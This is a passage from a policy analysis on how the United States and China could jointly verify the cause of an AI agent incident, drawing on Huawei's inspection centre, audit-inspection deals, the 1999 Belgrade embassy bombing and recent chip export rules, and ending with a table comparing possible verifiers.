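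Letting the buyer inspect the product is only a partial solution. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared British staff examined its equipment and source code. The centre found careless engineering, which British officials did not blame on Chinese state interference. By 2019 its oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because staff could not confirm that the code they had read matched the code in British networks. The following year Britain banned new Huawei equipment from its 5G networks, after American sanctions made Huawei's chip supply uncertain.

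Simple devices offer a better chance. Suppose an American firm supplies ten identical recorders, and Chinese inspectors choose nine at random to take apart and install the tenth. If the firm has rigged two or more, the inspectors will find at least one. If it has rigged only one, there is a 10 per cent chance that they install that one. The method works only if taking a recorder apart would reveal the back door, which is realistic for an optical splitter but much less so for a chip with billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an open research problem.

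Both countries also have laws that could stop an inquiry. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If the hospital's logs contained important data, sending them abroad could also require a security assessment. US export controls cover some hacking technology and could apply to technical details of the agent. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts Chinese access to large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data.

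These laws leave room for an agreement. Beijing can approve a transfer, and American controls on hacking technology exempt some information exchanged to respond to a cyber incident. Washington also recently removed a possible barrier, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. The November chip rule formally rescinded it, though it had never taken practical effect, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

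The two countries have already solved a similar legal problem in accounting. For years China kept American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets and sovereignty. After the two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they chose which audits to examine and interviewed staff. They could view some sensitive material but not take it away. That December the American regulator said it had obtained complete access for the first time.

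But Congress had threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges if China kept refusing. Nothing comparable would push either government to open its AI records.

### Accidents and accusations

Even a perfect inspection might not settle whether an event was an accident. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military agency. In June it sent a senior diplomat, Thomas Pickering, to Beijing to explain the errors in detail, but China rejected the explanation.

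The payments helped the two governments move on without agreeing about the cause. An AI agreement could do the same by requiring the responsible country to stop the agent, help repair the damage and pay for it, no matter who gave the order. A country would then gain less by disguising an attack as an accident.

Refusing an inspection can also count as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear verification sometimes treats a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Beijing sees a 10 per cent chance that an incident was a secret American operation. Washington would refuse to open the records after 80 per cent of operations but only 20 per cent of accidents. A refusal then raises the chance of an operation to:

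(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 per cent

An accident would still be more likely. If honest governments often refused, because they were protecting secrets, a refusal would tell Beijing even less.

Either side might also use the findings in a public campaign. The leak about the China Eastern crash showed that this can happen even when investigators cooperate. Accusations can also end cooperation, as the 1999 accusations ended the laboratory programme. The two governments could follow the practice of aviation investigators, who look for causes to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and publish an agreed list of facts without judging responsibility. A government that leaked more would lose access next time. This threat is weak if officials expect few further inspections, which is another reason to practise on small incidents.

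### Chips and the state of the relationship

The chip rule of 16 November restricts Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in other countries' data centres. According to The Vanguard USA, a data centre now needs a licence to obtain covered chips if it will give these companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

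Bessent's department helped write the rule, so Chinese officials could reasonably fear that anything an inspector learned about their data centres would help Washington write the next restriction. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now also identify their end users. That could help investigators trace an agent, but Beijing may see it as surveillance.

Despite the curbs, the leaders met three days later and reportedly agreed on the military pledge. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says that Trump often makes technology threats before such meetings, so Beijing may have expected one. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal could test the limits of the détente.

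Verification could also become part of a bargain. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could check how exported chips were used, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. That would give Beijing a reason to accept inspections, but Washington has not offered such a deal.

Chris McGuire, the former US official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, according to VOA. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each side sees cooperation as a risk to its position. McGuire still thinks talks could help both governments understand the dangers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that quick results on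 farm trade could build trust.

Other researchers think technical work can go further than diplomacy. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines whether joint research would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities for harm. It finds that work on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. In September 2024 two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, had already joined Western researchers in Venice in calling for research into ways for states to check AI safety claims.

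The two views are compatible, because McGuire is describing what governments will sign, while Bucknall and the Chinese scientists are describing what experts could safely study. The accounting inspections and the air crash inquiry suggest that specialists can work together when relations are poor, as long as each side needs something the other has. Neither government yet seems to feel that need strongly in AI, though a serious accident could change this quickly.

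Under either view, American and Chinese testers could hold a practice inquiry into a made-up incident, using an open-weight model, a fictional hospital and logs that contain no secrets. Each team would write its own report, and the two would then compare conclusions. This would reveal disagreements about method before anyone was in danger, but it would not show whether Washington or Beijing would open real records.

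### The candidates compared

The ratings below are our judgement of how acceptable each verifier would be to each government after a commercial accident like the one in Guangzhou. Neither government has stated a position on most of these verifiers, and all of them would be less acceptable if the incident involved a military system.

| Verifier | Access in practice | Acceptability to Washington | Acceptability to Beijing |
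|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Full access to its own records | High for American companies, low for Chinese ones | High for Chinese companies, low for American ones |
| Intelligence services | Whatever they can collect secretly | High for its own, very low for China's | High for its own, very low for America's |
| National testing institutes | Models that developers submit, and any open-weight model | High for CAISI, low for Chinese institutes | High for Chinese institutes, low for CAISI |
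| Outside evaluators such as METR | Six days at OpenAI, on the company's terms | Fairly high | Low, or moderate if a Chinese expert took part |
| UK's AI Security Institute | Voluntary tests of American models before release | High | Low |
| Singapore | No known incident inquiry | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Joint US–China team | Air crash inquiry in 2022, none known for AI | Low to moderate | Low to moderate, higher if China leads |
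| International body | Nuclear inspections, nothing comparable for AI | Very low | Moderate in principle, low for visits to Chinese sites |
| Two national teams with the same incident file | None yet, adapted from the draft treaty | Moderate | Moderate |
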